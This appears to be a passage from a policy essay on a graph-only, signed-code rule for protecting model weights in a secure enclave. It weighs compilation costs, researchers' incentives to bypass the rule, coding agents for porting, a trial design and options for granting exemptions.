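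TorchTPU also still uses graphs. *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a workflow in which developers debug in eager mode and then switch to `torch.compile` for production. Dynamo captures the graph, and TorchTPU translates it into StableHLO, the readable format that a gatekeeper would want. This is close to the route from proxy to protected model, except that TorchTPU's users can return to eager mode at any time.

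TorchTPU also gives a rough idea of how many operations a gatekeeper's list would need. It supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, and its developers have checked that it runs the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. If a list of that length covers most ordinary models, few researchers should need to request an exemption for a missing operation.

Google's researchers build the Gemini models in JAX, which makes them the best counterexample to the idea that researchers will always avoid graphs. However, JAX still lets them print any array they like, and not all of them chose their tools freely. In 2019, when Google still relied mainly on TensorFlow, The Gradient reported secondhand that many Google researchers wanted to use something else.

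### Who gains from the extra speed

Compiled code usually runs faster, which could make up for the trouble of tracing it if the job is long enough. For example, if compilation takes 20 minutes and makes the code 1.5 times as fast, it saves time only on jobs that would take more than an hour uncompiled.

| Eager running time | Time with compilation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 17 minutes lost |
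| 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| 10 days | 6.7 days | 3.3 days saved |

ezyang, in *Ways to use torch.compile* (2024), makes the same point: for very small experiments, and for jobs that crash, compilation time is "dead weight". The laboratory can avoid this loss by running short jobs from uncompiled graphs, but then the researcher gets no speedup to make up for the tracing.

Engineers on a ten-day run therefore have a reason to support the policy, but it burdens people running ten-minute experiments without benefiting them. TorchTPU may further weaken the case for compilation, because one of its eager modes merges operations as the program runs. Basile and colleagues report that this is 50% to more than 100% faster than running the operations one at a time.

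In large organisations, ezyang has seen people train models without realising that `torch.compile` was on, so researchers may not notice capture when it works. But when capture fails, ordinary `torch.compile` hides the failure by falling back to Python, and he says this fallback is what lets teams adopt it gradually. He also warns that any team using the compiler has to spend part of its "complexity budget" on it, and admits that the early promise of a speedup from a single added line was oversold.

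### What enforcement by machines changes

Workplace rules often fail because nothing enforces them. The SL5 draft would require accelerators to run only code with a valid signature, so a researcher in a hurry couldn't make an exception for themselves as the developers in the TensorFlow study did.

The pressure then moves to whoever can sign code or change the rule. An infrastructure team that receives fifty complaints a week may start approving operations it hasn't tested properly. A manager who sees a competitor release a model first may decide that one important project needs Python access. The machines would enforce these decisions just as they enforced the original policy.

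This is still an improvement, because signatures and exemptions leave records that security staff can count, while quietly ignoring a rule does not. But machines in the weight enclave can't detect work that has moved elsewhere, so I would look most carefully for signs of trouble outside the enclave.

### Coding agents as porting labour

Much of the work of complying with a graph-only policy is tedious rewriting, which a laboratory could give to coding agents. The measurements so far are promising but incomplete. When Feng and colleagues had an agent check its JAX ports against the running PyTorch originals, the agent's score rose from 0.649 to 0.723, still well below the reference ports' score.

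*Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar method. It runs the PyTorch code, saves the results and tests the JAX translation against them. The paper says that language models "still struggle with strict framework translation", and some of the problems it lists wouldn't cause an error message. For example, PyTorch calculates with 32-bit numbers by default, while the paper's target JAX code uses 16-bit ones.

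Keeping the code in PyTorch and removing its graph breaks should be easier than porting it. A rule-based tool already removed 73% of the breaks in the Hugging Face models that Kashmira and colleagues tested. PyTorch has published instructions for agents that do this work, but nobody seems to have measured how often the agents succeed on real training code. Google's tools for agents that move PyTorch models to TPUs were still in preview in October 2026, according to Help Net Security.

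Agents may also help with the compliance budget, since an agent can resubmit a rejected graph twenty times so that the researcher doesn't have to. But the researcher still has to wait for the result, and neither the researcher nor the agent can inspect an activation that the graph didn't return. Agents can therefore take over most of the rewriting, but the limits on what researchers can see would remain as frustrating as before.

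### Measuring it in a trial

A laboratory could test whether researchers would bypass the policy by applying it to a few teams for three months, rather than relying on analogy. The trial should include researchers who train large models, researchers who work on reinforcement learning and researchers who study interpretability. Each group's results should be reported separately, because an average would hide the differences between them.

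| Measure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs captured | Share of weight-reading jobs that run as graphs, by number and by computing time | The share by number stops rising |
| Time from idea to result | Days from the first written note to a usable answer, including waiting | The slowest tenth of projects keep getting slower |
| Exemptions | Requests, approvals, renewals and the reason for each | Renewals rise while new requests fall |
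| Work on unprotected models | Share of experiments and computing time, and the ability of the best such model | The best unprotected model catches up with the protected one |

The share of jobs captured as graphs can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by computing time or by number of jobs. Suppose the teams run 1,000 jobs a week that read the weights. Ten are large training runs that use 90% of the computing time, and all ten run as graphs. Of the other 990, only 600 do. Graphs then account for 96% of the computing time but 61% of the jobs. A manager who saw only the first figure would think the policy was nearly complete, while 390 experiments a week still needed another way to read the weights.

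The trial teams will also be getting used to isolated rooms and signed software, which may lengthen their time from idea to result. To separate these delays from those caused by the graph rule, the laboratory could give a second group the same restrictions but let it run signed Python programs inside the enclave, which the SL5 draft appears to allow. Any difference between the groups would then come from the graph rule. If possible, the laboratory should assign projects to the groups at random, because volunteers would probably be more interested in compilers than most people are, which could bias the result.

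Timings will miss ideas that researchers abandon before getting a result. The Gradient raises the question of how many promising ideas are abandoned because a framework has no easy way to express them, and a graph-only policy could have the same effect without anyone complaining. Researchers in both groups could keep a short list of the experiments they considered and dropped, with the reason for each. If the graph group drops many more because of the tools, the policy is hindering research more than the timings show.

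Exemptions will be common in the first few weeks, as teams run into missing operations and unsupported Python. This is normal, and new requests should fall as the infrastructure team fixes these problems. Renewals are more informative because they reveal the problems nobody has fixed. If new requests fall from 30 a month to 9 while renewals rise from 5 to 16, total requests drop by almost a third even though more people are avoiding graphs long-term.

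Three quiet months may also not include the worst case, a large run that fails at night and leaves thousands of accelerators idle. The laboratory could rehearse this by restoring a saved model from an old failure and asking engineers who don't know the cause to find it through graphs. If that takes them two days instead of two hours, managers will probably switch the policy off the first time a real run fails this way.

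The trial has to start well before a laboratory needs the protection. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach its highest level within six months of deciding to. Converting a large codebase could use up most of that time, even without a trial.

### Designing exceptions

Some exceptions are unavoidable, since a few kinds of work need interactive access. A laboratory that allows none will probably end up granting them in a hurry, without any procedure. These are the main designs, which it can combine:

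| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing exemption for a team | No delays | Nobody has a reason to end it |
| Exemption that expires | Ends unless somebody acts | Renewal can become automatic |
| Approval by two people | One tired or dishonest person can't grant it alone | Slow in an emergency |
| Supervised session on the protected machines | Allows open-ended exploration | Takes up a second person's time |

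I think exemptions should expire by default. The developer who removed `tf.function` for debugging and left it out had nothing to remind them to put it back, whereas an exemption with an end date lapses even if everyone forgets about it. One or two weeks is long enough for most investigations. To renew an exemption, a team should have to say what it still can't do with a graph, so that the infrastructure team knows what to fix next.

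Two-person approval fits the SL5 draft, which already calls for dual authorization of critical operations on protected models. Two-person approval works only if the approvers are independent. If both report to the manager whose project is late, the second approval adds very little protection. For emergencies, the laboratory could keep two approvers on call and let them grant a few hours of access, with a review the next day.

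The limit on data leaving the enclave can also stay in force during an exception to the graph rule. At the 5 kilobytes per second calculated earlier for an 80-billion-parameter model, a four-hour session in ordinary Python could send out at most 72 megabytes, or about 0.04% of the weights. With that limit in place, the laboratory can allow supervised sessions fairly freely. A session could still damage the weights or plant something in them, so the researcher should work on a copy that the laboratory deletes afterwards.

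If most renewals come from one kind of research, the laboratory should stop treating that research as an exception. An interpretability team that renews its access every two weeks for a year needs a permanent, supervised place to work inside the enclave, with its own staff and output limit. Allowing that would require relaxing the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding environments.
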